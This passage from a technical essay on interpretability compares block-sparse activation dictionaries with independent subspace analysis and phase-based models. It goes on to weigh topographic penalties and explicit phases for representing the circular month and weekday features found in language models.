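The claim that block-sparse featurizers continue an older idea is correct about the basic unit. In both ISA and the newer dictionaries, the unit is a subspace, the norm of the coefficients within it measures its activity, and its internal axes are arbitrary. By the derivation above, their penalties also belong to one family.

Hyvärinen and Hoyer had already learned the groups in 2000, and by 2009 Kavukcuoglu and colleagues had combined an overcomplete dictionary, overlapping groups and a one-pass encoder. The newer work applies non-overlapping groups to activations, selects a fixed number of groups and trains dictionaries with up to 32,768 groups.

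Fel and colleagues overstate one contrast with earlier work. They write that the older models, including Cadieu and Olshausen's 2012 model, discard the direction inside a subspace by pooling to obtain invariance, but the 2012 model keeps the direction as a phase. The contrast holds better for the energy model and the interpretation of ISA as a model of complex cells.

The comparison with neurons also fits ISA better than it fits activation dictionaries. Fel and colleagues describe the classical idea as a feature carried by a coordinated group of neurons. In ISA, each filter models a simple cell, so a group of filters corresponds to a group of cells. In an activation dictionary, each direction usually combines many of the network's units, so a group of directions spans a subspace of the whole population's activity, and the same unit can contribute to many groups.

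The assumptions also have different support. Researchers had measured circular, heavy-tailed distributions in images before they built models around them. Fel and colleagues present the sum of low-dimensional manifolds as a hypothesis about activations, and show that block sparsity follows from it. They expect it to fit language and video less well. Although the mathematics is closely related, the success of ISA on photographs doesn't test this hypothesis, so the evidence has to come from activations.

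### What a topographic dictionary could add

A topographic dictionary would replace separate groups with overlapping neighbourhoods on a grid, so features of different dimensions could use different numbers of neighbouring directions. This would avoid the need for a mixture of group sizes, which Jerpelea and Ananthram could not train successfully. They also followed 83 pairs of groups that came to share a feature. Both groups began to specialise in it early in training, grew more alike for a while and then moved apart until they covered nearly perpendicular parts of it. A topographic penalty is lower when directions that are active together lie side by side, so it would at least encourage such parts to become neighbours.

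The overlap has a cost, however. Suppose that two neighbouring directions in a long row represent a ring, with coefficients cos t and sin t and neighbourhoods of three. Two neighbourhoods contain both coefficients, and two others contain only one each. Dividing by three as before, the penalty is

(2 + |cos t| + |sin t|) / 3

With neighbourhoods of three, the topographic penalty on two adjacent directions is 1 at 0° and 1.14 at 45°. The penalty on a separate group of two is the same at both angles, while that of ordinary sparse coding differs by 41 per cent. Neighbourhoods of five reduce the difference to 8 per cent, but encourage more directions to become active together. A flat grid also gives each direction only a few close neighbours, and it could place months next to weekdays just because texts often mention both. Training might still get stuck, since Jerpelea and Ananthram found that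 once a group has begun to represent a feature, the feature rarely moves to another group.

### What phases could add

A dictionary with explicit phases could connect planes that belong to the same concept. The month embeddings contain a second circle, on which the months go around twice per year. Moving forward by one month should turn the phase by 30° on the first circle and by 60° on the second. Storan and colleagues measured median steps of 31° and 66°. The phases of two gratings of different frequency also change in a fixed ratio when the image shifts. A second layer like that of Cadieu and Olshausen could learn the ratio for the months and so link their two planes, which a dictionary with groups of two would list separately.

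To train such a layer, researchers could replace successive film frames with pairs of prompts that differ only in the month. They could also test whether a network has a general operation for "next". If it does, one component might turn weekdays by about 51° and months by 30°. However, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months through ordinary numbers and does not rotate the month circle, which gives some reason for doubt. The phases would also need a different prior from the uniform one used for images, which makes angles between weekdays as likely as the days themselves. A weekday feature would need a prior with seven peaks.
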